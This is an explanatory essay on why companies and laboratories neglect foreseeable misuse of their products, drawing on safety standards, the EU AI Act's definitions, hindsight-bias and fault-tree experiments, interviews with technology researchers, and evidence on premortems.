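# Why organisations underanalyse the misuse of their own products

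## What counts as misuse, and how neglect of it can be shown

A product is misused when its user or a third party uses it in a way that its maker did not intend and that causes harm. Misuse may be malicious, as when a stalker hides a luggage tracker in someone's car, or careless, as when a parent gives a toddler a toy meant for older children. A competent maker can predict much of this from ordinary knowledge of how people behave, yet companies and laboratories release many products without working out what people might do with them. Underanalysis means examining misuse less than would be worthwhile if everyone's losses counted, not only the maker's.

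Several fields have studied parts of the problem, each with its own vocabulary. Safety engineers write standards about foreseeable misuse, sociologists have argued about unanticipated consequences since the 1930s, and psychologists have measured how knowing the outcome of an event changes people's judgement of it. Their work bears on whether an organisation neglected misuse at all, which has to be established before the neglect can be explained. The maker of a harmful product may have looked hard for possible misuse and been unlucky.

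### Misuse and its neighbours

If an electric kettle's thermostat fails and the kettle starts a fire, that is a malfunction. If someone scalds a hand while pouring tea, that is an accident in normal use. If someone heats cooking oil in the kettle, that is misuse. Intended use can also cause harm, as a cigarette does when someone smokes it as the maker intended. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German body concerned with occupational safety and standards, treats faults and misuse as separate items in a machine maker's risk analysis.

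The line between misuse and accident is less clear in practice. *Design to fail?* (Schaub and Badke-Schaub, 2024) gives examples of foreseeable human error around machinery, including an operator who accidentally presses the wrong button and a technician who does maintenance without properly switching the machine off. The operator has had an accident in normal use, while the technician has misused the machine, because the maker meant it to be off during maintenance. A designer may guard against both with the same cover or interlock, but foreseeing them takes different kinds of thinking. The operator didn't do what they meant to do, whereas the technician was following a plan of their own, probably to save time, and the maker has to imagine that plan.

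Not every unplanned use is misuse. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, for example, usually without harm. Guidance from ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, allows for uses beyond those in the maker's information that should not be regarded as misuse.

### When misuse is reasonably foreseeable

The standard definition comes from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish for people who write safety standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This covers the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Intended use is use in line with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage.

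The test is an objective one. It turns on what people predictably do, and a maker who says "we never thought of that" has not met it. ISO/IEC anticipate the complaint that customers are simply using the product wrongly, and answer that designers should consider known, predictable behaviour anyway. (Product liability law imposes a related duty.)

Foreseeable misuse can include deliberate wrongdoing. ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives the medical-device version of the definition and notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. But medical standards also have a category of "abnormal use", and Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, lists sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information as the standard examples. Its own illustration is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's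 alarms because they are a distraction. The technician is certainly reckless, but the user's blame doesn't determine what the maker could have predicted. People do switch off alarms that annoy them, so a maker who classes this as abnormal use and analyses it no further has missed a foreseeable misuse.

The European Union's AI Act has a definition similar to Guide 51's. Point 13 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, covers use outside an AI system's intended purpose that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Guide 51 is about people and doesn't include interaction between systems, but an AI system may do harm because another program calls on it in a way nobody planned.

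White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition for leaving open whose intention counts: the provider's, a third party's, or that of the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. This criticism seems too strong, because point 12 of the same article of the Act ties intended purpose to what the provider has written in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. General-purpose systems raise a harder problem. If a provider advertises a model for writing, coding, advice and whatever else the customer has in mind, very little falls outside the intended purpose, so very little counts as misuse. Regulators will have to deal with such questions before long, because the requirements for most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

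### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Companies often describe harm from misuse as an "unintended consequence". The phrase descends from a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, but his title referred to *unanticipated* consequences. People anticipate whatever they intend, so an unanticipated consequence is always unintended. An unintended consequence may still be anticipated, as when a doctor prescribes a strong drug knowing its side effects. Misuse is by definition something the maker did not intend, so a company that calls it unintended tells the public nothing about what it knew.

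Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that the term "unintended consequences" excuses technology makers for harm they could have foreseen. They describe an enthusiast for "smart cities" who wants central control of traffic so that ambulances get through faster. A colleague points out that the same system would permit mass surveillance, and that one hack could spread across a whole city. The enthusiast shrugs and says there are always unintended consequences, although the colleague has just predicted these ones. In Parvin and Pollock's view, the term now covers harms that makers can see coming but regard as outside their specialism, and so leave for ethics boards or policy makers to deal with later. Merton had already described something similar. Alongside ignorance and error he named "the imperious immediacy of interest", in which people care so much about the immediate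 result that they do not consider any other.

The ambulance conversation is a composite of encounters the two scholars had over the years, so it can't be used to estimate how often makers use the phrase this way. The logical point holds regardless of how often they do. But some misuse does surprise competent people, so it would be a mistake to treat every claim of surprise as false.

### Three failures

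Suppose a firm sells a light folding stool for sitting on, and a customer stands on it to change a light bulb and falls. The fall could have three different explanations.

*Not imagined.* Nobody at the firm ever thought of a customer standing on the stool.

Nobody investigated the misuse. A designer said that people would probably stand on the seat, and the others agreed, but nobody put a heavy weight on it or rang a few customers to ask.

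The firm did not act on its test result. It saw the stool's legs fold under an adult's weight, but shipped the stool because the season was starting.

The same injury calls for different remedies depending on what the firm knew. A checklist or a more imaginative outsider might have helped a firm that never thought of someone standing on the product, but not one that had already seen the legs fold. Where people suspect a problem and leave it alone, somebody needs the time to investigate and a reason to want to. That reason may be missing, because some of these cases are wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information that is easy to get because having it would create an obligation or a cost.

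Writers on the subject tend to conflate failing to recognise misuse with recognising it and excusing it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Tech Companies Don’t See Their Biggest Problems Coming* uses the heading "obliviousness to potential abuse" for both developers who fail to recognise problems and developers who persuade themselves that progress requires the damage, although the second group is aware of the damage.

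People in an organisation also know different things. The designer may have known about the legs while the director did not, so "the firm knew" is usually too crude. It is better to ask who knew what, and when.

### What would show that an organisation looked too little

Neither harm nor a clean record shows by itself whether a firm neglected misuse. One better starting point is the procedure that a competent maker would have followed. ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and others whom the product affects; identifying the intended use and assessing the foreseeable misuse; identifying the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal; estimating and evaluating the risk to each group; and reducing the risk until it is tolerable. It also recommends that standards include guidance on documenting the result. The guide is meant for writers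 of standards and does not itself bind manufacturers, but a firm that had followed this procedure would have a file to show. The file ought to contain misuse scenarios, which are concrete accounts of who misuses the product, how, for what purpose and with what harm.

An empty file is therefore evidence, though fairly weak on its own. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that design processes could include an assessment of impacts, but not all do. The gap may reflect industry-wide habits, and it doesn't show which of the three failures occurred.

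A failure of imagination is the hardest to prove because the investigator is looking for something absent. The best sign is that other people with no special knowledge thought of the misuse beforehand. For example, a competitor may have printed a caution about it, or a similar product may have already hurt someone. Strong evidence of a failure to investigate is a written suspicion that nobody followed up, even though a check would have been cheap. Evidence of a failure to act is a finding that predates the release. Even then, the firm may have analysed the misuse well and judged the risk worth taking, in which case the dispute is about whose losses it counted.

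### Hindsight

All of this evidence depends on dates because of hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out believe that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments first published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was untrue for three of those groups.

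Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had occurred rated it likelier than students who knew no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, with a range of 3.6 to 23.4. For example, students who knew no ending rated a British victory 33.8% likely, while those told it had occurred rated it 57.2% likely. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was greatest for the outcomes that had looked least likely. This is a problem for anyone who judges misuse after the fact, because much serious misuse looks unlikely beforehand.

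Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The Nepal passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one run, students who were not told the outcome rated the relevance of this line at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while students who were told that the British had won rated it at 5.78. In the same way, an old memo can seem more important once the harm it mentions has happened.

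Fischhoff also tested whether people could set aside their knowledge of the outcome. In a second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess what other students, ignorant of the outcome, had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The third task is close to that of a board of inquiry, whose members know about the injury and must say what the designers could have foreseen. Knowing the outcome can also distort people's memories of their own predictions. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had occurred. An employee who sincerely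 remembers having foreseen a scandal may therefore be wrong.

The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failures added a measure of depressive symptoms to the original design, so they may come from related projects and not be independent tests. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. The bias looks real, but we can't assume the effect is always ten points.

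Hindsight bias does not excuse every failure to foresee misuse. If a panel puts the foreseeability of some misuse at 90% after the event, and knowing the outcome has doubled the odds, the corrected figure is still about 82%.

A warning dated before the harm avoids the main problem, hindsight, because its author did not know the outcome. It can still mislead, since the investigator who finds it does. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the surprise at Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A company's files may hold hundreds of worries, only one of which came true, and picking out that one reintroduces hindsight. So it matters how many equally urgent warnings came to nothing, how specific this one was, and whether it reached anybody who could act on it. Fischhoff thought it unfair to condemn people for the occasional surprise when information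 is limited, while Parvin and Pollock had the opposite worry. Dated documents are the best protection against both mistakes.

### The cases nobody hears about

Good documents do not solve a further problem, which is how the cases come to anyone's attention. They become famous because they went wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 products reach the market, and that for 400 of them someone inside the company writes a warning about misuse that managers ignore. One product in a hundred ends in scandal, whether or not there was a warning. Journalists covering the ten scandals find an ignored memo in four of them. Those memos look damning even though warnings do not predict scandal in this example. Nobody looks for the other 396 memos, because those products caused no scandal. Real warnings presumably have some predictive value, but a collection of scandals cannot show how much.

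The article in MIT Sloan Management Review lists five blind spots of technology companies, beginning with too much early success, and draws its evidence from Facebook after the company's data scandal. It discusses no companies that succeeded early and had no such crisis, so it can't show whether early success blinds companies.

Misuse that a maker analysed and prevented is even harder to find. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design above guards, and guards above information for users, since guards can fail and people ignore instructions. But a successful design change leaves no accidents to show that it was needed. If the stool firm widens the legs before launch, nobody falls, and the customer on the stool with the light bulb never learns that there was a problem. The firm has little reason to publicise the change. Famous cases therefore tend to give an inflated impression of how often makers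 neglect misuse, and little idea of what analysis achieves. They also leave out makers who never analysed misuse and suffered no consequences, so the true extent of neglect could be larger or smaller than the cases suggest.

Case studies are still useful for tracing a warning through an organisation and finding where it stopped. To learn how often warnings stop there, a researcher also needs the unremarkable cases, which means studying every warning a company received, or every firm that sold a similar product, whatever the outcome.

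## Why designers leave misuse off the list

A firm that never imagined a misuse has usually still made a list of risks, and nobody at the firm notices that the misuse is missing from it.

For example, a team designing a luggage tracker starts from the intended user, a traveller whose suitcase is lost, and the intended task, finding the suitcase. It then looks for anything that could stop the traveller from succeeding, such as a flat battery, a weak signal in a crowded baggage hall, or an app that confuses somebody who has just got off a night flight. These risks are real, and the team solves most of them. By the end, its list of problems is long enough to look complete.

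When designers list the ways a tracker could fail, they leave out the stalker who hides one in someone's car, because the tracker works perfectly for the stalker. Longer battery life helps the stalker as much as it helps a traveller tracking luggage. Designers also miss careless misuse when they look only for failures, because the customer is using the product for a different task, such as standing on a folding stool instead of sitting on it.

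In *The Inconvenient Public*, Fischhoff and Merz (1994) write that after an accident, producers remember all the care they took, see nothing ambiguous in the instructions, and "would not have dreamed of" using the product as the injured person did. They add that few technical people have significant training in behavioural science and, more speculatively, that some may have chosen engineering because it promised more predictability than dealing with people. There is good experimental evidence, though, for the final step, in which people treat a list as complete.

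### The missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a set of experiments on such diagrams in *Fault Trees*. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

College students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was called "all other problems", and the instructions said that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

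Some students saw the whole tree of car problems, while others saw it without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Students with the whole tree gave those three branches a combined 39% and "all other problems" 7.8%. Students with the shortened tree should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8%, since it now included the missing branches, but they gave it only 14%. They spread most of the difference over the branches they could still see, so that the battery's share, for example, was 43.2% rather than 26.4%.

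| Who judged the pruned tree | Branches missing | "All other" with full tree | Correct figure for pruned tree | Figure people gave | Part of the missing share they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

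A second study produced the same pattern. People with a pruned tree also rated the overall chance of a starting failure lower than people with the full tree did. This may be the more worrying result for misuse, because it suggests that a team with a gap in its list will underestimate the total danger as well as the missing part.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students only 16%. The groups were small (13 other mechanics judged the full tree), so the difference could be chance. But a later test, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still failed to adjust completely.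 Expertise seems to help, but the mechanics surely knew about ignition faults and still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

People given a diagram by a researcher may reasonably assume that whoever drew it included the main causes. If so, the experiments would be evidence about trust in experts, and very little about how a team reads its own list. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility, against two others. The first was availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which would lead people to give the missing causes little weight because nothing on the page brings them to mind. The second was ambiguity, in which people do think of the missing causes but count them under a branch that is still there, as when someone treats an ignition fault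 as an engine problem.

To separate availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, asked people to generate causes of the fault, and separately examined how people sorted causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever the designer of a tree could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree looks like.

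Telling a team to be suspicious of its list probably won't help much. The team needs a way to bring the missing cases to mind, which premortems and misuse cases are meant to provide. Some causes also fit more than one category. In the car experiment, "lights left on" appears under the battery branch, although it is something a driver does. If a team sorts its risks by component, careless behaviour is scattered among the parts, and nobody sees how much there is or what kinds are missing.

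Availability also affects which misuse a team remembers. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they should worry about. Kates blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". A firm that has had a scandal over fake accounts will presumably think of fake accounts next time.

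The fault-tree experiments are limited because participants only judged a diagram that someone else had drawn. The results help to explain why a short list feels complete, but not why misuse in particular would be missing from it. Two other biases are relevant to that omission.

### Knowing too much about the product

People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether money, practice or a market would eliminate this bias. Fifty-one business students read investment reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's 1980 earnings. Other students then read the same reports with the true 1980 figure included, and guessed what the first group had predicted. They earned money for accurate guesses, so they had a financial reason to ignore the true figure.

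They couldn't ignore it. Camerer and colleagues describe the error with a simple formula:

guess about others = w × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − w) × (what the others really think)

The value of w measures the bias, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the informed person acts as though everyone knew the same things). The guesses generally fell in between. One group learned the right answer after every guess and did no better than a group that got no feedback. A third set of students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, and trading cut the bias by about half.

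Suppose 40% of customers know that a cleaning spray is dangerous if mixed with bleach, and the chemist who developed it is certain of the danger. If w in the formula is 0.5, the chemist will guess that 70% of customers know (half of 100 plus half of 40). The chemist will therefore expect 30% to be unaware of the danger, when the real figure is 60%, and may think a warning on page 12 of a leaflet is enough.

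This is an extrapolation from company earnings to cleaning products, and it applies mainly to careless misuse. Stalkers and fraudsters may understand a product very well, and a designer who overestimates their knowledge makes no dangerous mistake. The finding about feedback may not hold more generally, because eight guesses about company earnings may have been too few to learn from. Fischhoff and Merz point out that weather forecasters, who get prompt and unambiguous feedback, judge their own certainty remarkably well. When they are 70% confident of rain, it rains almost exactly 70% of the time. Designers get worse feedback than either group, since reports of misuse reach them late, if at all.

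A team could get round the curse of knowledge by asking people who don't know the product. But in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found that most participants in one experiment chose to hire informed advisers to help them predict how uninformed people would perform. A manager who asks the most senior engineer how beginners will behave is making much the same choice. Across three experiments, participants valued extra information even when acquiring it lowered their earnings.

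### Judging the project from its own plan

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. People taking the inside view work out how their own project will unfold, while people taking the outside view look at how similar projects turned out. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied the difference in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, using predictions of how long a task would take.

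In their first study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their final-year theses. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, not counting four who hadn't finished when the records stopped. Fewer than a third met their estimate. The interviewer also asked when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". The average answer was 48.6 days, and only about half the students finished even by the date they had given.

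That second question closely resembles the one a manager asks at a risk review. The students were trying to imagine the worst, but most seem to have imagined their own plan with some delays added. A team trying to imagine the worst for its luggage tracker may likewise think of a recall or a bad review, both of which still assume that a traveller is using the tracker to find a suitcase.

The outside view would mean asking what people did with earlier products that revealed someone's location. Buehler and colleagues say people don't readily do this because it's often unclear which past cases are similar, and because people explain away the cases that don't suit them. In two of the studies, participants put their earlier failures down to external, temporary causes specific to the occasion. A design team can do the same with a competitor's scandal by blaming the competitor's management.

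Students' optimism about deadlines disappeared when the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the new prediction. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time also made more use of past experience, but they overestimated the time. Outsiders may therefore see more dangers than there are. These results may not carry over exactly from theses to misuse, which is rarer than lateness and much less well documented.

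### Important, but rarely done

Most of the participants in these experiments weren't making anything that could hurt people. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers who were building systems that the public used or might one day use. The interviews covered all unintended consequences, not just misuse. All 20 researchers called the subject important, and 18 had already seen unintended consequences of their own work, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

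The researchers thought about misuse only when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement, or after something had gone wrong. The two main barriers were the lack of a settled method and the pressure to publish quickly. Many also lacked experience of the problem, or colleagues from different backgrounds who might have spotted it. Junior researchers relied on their advisers to catch problems, while some professors thought students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses. Several researchers relied on their institutional review board, the university committee that vets research on human participants, but American rules bar these boards from considering a study's effects on society at large.

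Good intentions were another reason for not looking. A professor who works on language technology said the research was meant to reduce an existing problem, "so it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". The professor is taking the inside view by judging the project by its aim, which is a poor guide to what a stranger will do with the product.

Pang and Reinecke (2023) conclude in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* that many technologists want to anticipate consequences but don't know how. That is probably true of some, but card decks and other tools for the purpose already exist, and none of the 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues routinely used them. One interviewee said that a computer vision project had made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come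 to terms with this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". According to Do and colleagues, the researcher hadn't anticipated the result, but it was easy to foresee that a spy agency would use computer vision for surveillance.

Twenty academics don't represent product teams in general. Do and colleagues suspect that academics have less incentive than companies to examine consequences, because they are less likely to face a public backlash. Companies might therefore do better, although they also have deadlines.

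### Imagination, or who is in the room

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the best-known version of the idea that designers leave out misuse because they fail to imagine it. They offer this as a conjecture and take the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They studied 35 papers for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting that had just begun to require statements about possible harmful uses.

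Many of the statements were poor. Some authors wrote as though harm meant only war or mass disaster, others as though theoretical work were exempt. One paper conceded that its method might fail in extreme cases, but stated that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Other statements were better, including one that considered people who review and label data by hand for a living.

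The trouble is that an impact statement records what its authors chose to write. An author who thinks of a nasty use for a method may prefer not to describe it to the reviewers. Boyarskaya and colleagues themselves found authors who treated the statement as a "sales pitch", and a sales pitch leaves things out on purpose. The statements are consistent with a failure of imagination, but they are also consistent with authors who imagined the harm and kept quiet. (People can also take care not to find out, which is a different problem again.)

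One test of the conjecture is whether other people thought of what the makers missed, which would show that the misuse was imaginable. The interviews by Do and colleagues contain a few such cases. Reddit commenters who watched a video of one researcher's project raised something the researcher had never considered, which helped persuade the researcher to change topic. A student who had taken an ethics class pointed out serious problems that an assistant professor had overlooked. Another team put a demonstration online, expecting few visitors, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to trip it up.

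The number of commenters alone might explain the Reddit case, so it doesn't show that outsiders are better than insiders at thinking of misuse. Suppose that anyone who looks at a product has a 1% chance of thinking of a particular misuse. The chance that at least one member of a ten-person team thinks of it is then about 10%. Among 1,000 commenters, somebody almost certainly will, even if no commenter is more imaginative than the engineers. A fair test would give equal numbers of insiders and outsiders the same description of a product and compare the misuse scenarios they wrote down.

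Still, the kind of person consulted probably matters as well as the number. The student saw the professor's problem without a crowd's help. Boyarskaya and colleagues emphasise that the people at risk are often neither users nor developers, such as an academic whose students rate them on a website without asking. Someone stalked with a luggage tracker is in the same position. They have no part in the story of the traveller and the suitcase, so a team working from that story has no reason to invite them or wonder what they would say.

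The mechanics' results suggest inviting people who know how things go wrong. Knowing how cars break down seems to have helped the mechanics a little, whereas the students who knew the companies' true earnings were worse at guessing what uninformed people would think. A design team usually knows far more about how its product works than about how things go wrong. Someone who works with victims of stalking knows how abusers find people, and may need only a minute with a tracker to see the danger.

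Even the right outsiders can be consulted too early. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1982 that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since people predict some misuse from a sketch. But the Reddit commenters were reacting to a video, and the public to a working demonstration. A team that wants help from outsiders has to show them something definite while it can still change the design.

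## Premortems, misuse cases and threat modelling

Premortems and threat models are the usual tools for identifying overlooked misuse before a product ships. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and writes down why. In threat modelling, a team systematically lists who might attack or abuse a system, how, and with what effect. A small company can afford both. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on risks other than misuse.

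### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the procedure in two pages of the *Harvard Business Review*:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including the ones they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
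4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed and to explain why, instead of asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Klein recommends this largely because people who know about a weakness are often reluctant to mention it during planning. When their task is to explain a failure, they can point out weaknesses without seeming disloyal.

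The article's examples fit that reasoning. One team was preparing algorithms for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so it would take hours to run. The developers had already written a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive blamed the imaginary failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

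Both times, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. The examples show people speaking up about a suspicion, which is valuable, but they are poor evidence that a premortem helps a team think of a misuse that no member has already considered.

Contractors at US Department of Energy sites have used premortems since about 2007. Their industry group, EFCOG, described a fuller version in a 2017 position paper, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. Team members write silently for up to 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth are still writing. The whole team then works out a response to each risk. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

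### What the experiments measured

The only research Klein cites is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to the article, people who picture something as having already happened become 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". But Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study who imagined the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might happen, and that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that would have listed ten ways to fail might list thirteen, and the extra three could be trivial. The stronger claim has still spread. EFCOG, for example, cite the article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

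Several later experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is welcome if a plan is bad, but without a measure of this plan's quality, we can't tell whether the students were better judges of it or just gloomier. The later rise might reflect a better plan or only relief.

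Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a computer security plan. The students imagined an email from their university's IT department that reported a possible breach and gave them five days to change their password or lose access. Their confidence in the plan fell more after a premortem than after imagining its success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better than people working alone. An obvious misuse of the email is for a fraudster to send the same message to steal passwords. Counting the students who noticed this would have tested the premortem on misuse directly, but Keysor and colleagues reported only ratings of confidence and understanding.

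The most useful experiment for a product team is Gallop and Bischoff's (2016) study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins, the participants worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six, and each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only had a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored every risk without knowing which technique had produced it. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and identified more of the rare and damaging events that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

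That last result is stronger evidence than a fall in confidence, because it compares the teams' ideas with what went wrong. But the sample was small, since 101 people in teams of four to six make at most 25 teams, and these were divided between two techniques. The task was also about engineering problems rather than other uses people might find for a working torpedo.

There is some evidence that premortems change behaviour. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, carried out six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. With the premortem they committed fewer fouls, fixated less and took no longer. The advantage over asking for the worst case is less certain. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave no more reasons or solutions than those who described a worst-case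 scenario, although the kinds of reasons differed. Another 82 people, working on a complex and unfamiliar plan, did give more reasons with the premortem. A team that has time might do both exercises, since they seem to produce different kinds of reasons.

EFCOG has the largest collection of premortems from real projects. At the Savannah River nuclear site, teams identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems over almost eight years. The premortems took about three hours each on average. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 came from premortems. The other 112 came from later reviews, in which teams went through the project activity by activity using guide lists.

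EFCOG concludes from this that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques. The comparison is unfair because the method used first finds the easy risks, and the second can only add what is left. The figures do show that premortems miss some risks. Serious risks made up about the same proportion of what each method found, so the premortems seem to have missed roughly a quarter of the serious risks, as well as a quarter of the rest. After a premortem, a team looking for misuse should therefore go through its product again with a list.

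### Blaming the bad user

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer found a side effect that matters for misuse. They ran a pilot and three preregistered studies with a total of 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some participants imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined that they had done well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no imagining exercise.

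The premortem reduced confidence, as its supporters would expect. It also led people to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success. The premortem made no difference to whether participants took a later chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

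Luck decides many basketball games, so some of this blame may have been accurate. The participants were also individuals thinking about their own results, and a design team may behave differently. Publication has also been slow. A version appeared in the proceedings of the Academy of Management (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022). A later CV listed the work as still in progress under a new title (Gandhi, 2024), and the following year's CV records talks and prizes for it but no journal article (Gandhi, 2025). Although the study is large, it is best treated as preliminary.

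But misuse makes it unusually easy for a team to blame an outside cause. "A criminal abused it" is a true explanation of how a luggage tracker came to hurt someone, and nobody in the meeting feels the need to add to it. The team will have imagined the misuse without finding anything to change in the product. A facilitator could ask for a second column beside each reason, naming the company decision that made the abuse easy. None of these experiments tested such an instruction, but it would take only a few more minutes.

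The list also has to be written down and kept after the meeting. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems on government strategy quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. They feared leaks to the press or Congress, and thought that some participants might use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. Secrecy probably does make people franker, but it leaves nobody with a document to follow up. If harm comes later, an investigator can't tell whether nobody imagined the misuse or somebody mentioned it and the others dropped it.

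### A premortem for a location tag

The usual way of describing the failure is also wrong for misuse. In EFCOG's version, the facilitator tells the team that the project is way over budget and long past its due date, and that "lawsuits are flying". A team designing a location tag for luggage would respond to this with flat batteries and late suppliers. Since a stalker's tag works perfectly well, a premortem on misuse has to start from a product that succeeds:

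> It is two years from now. The tag has sold better than we hoped, and it works as we designed it. This morning a newspaper reports that somebody used one to hurt another person. Write down who did it, what they wanted, how the tag helped them, and which of our decisions made it easy.

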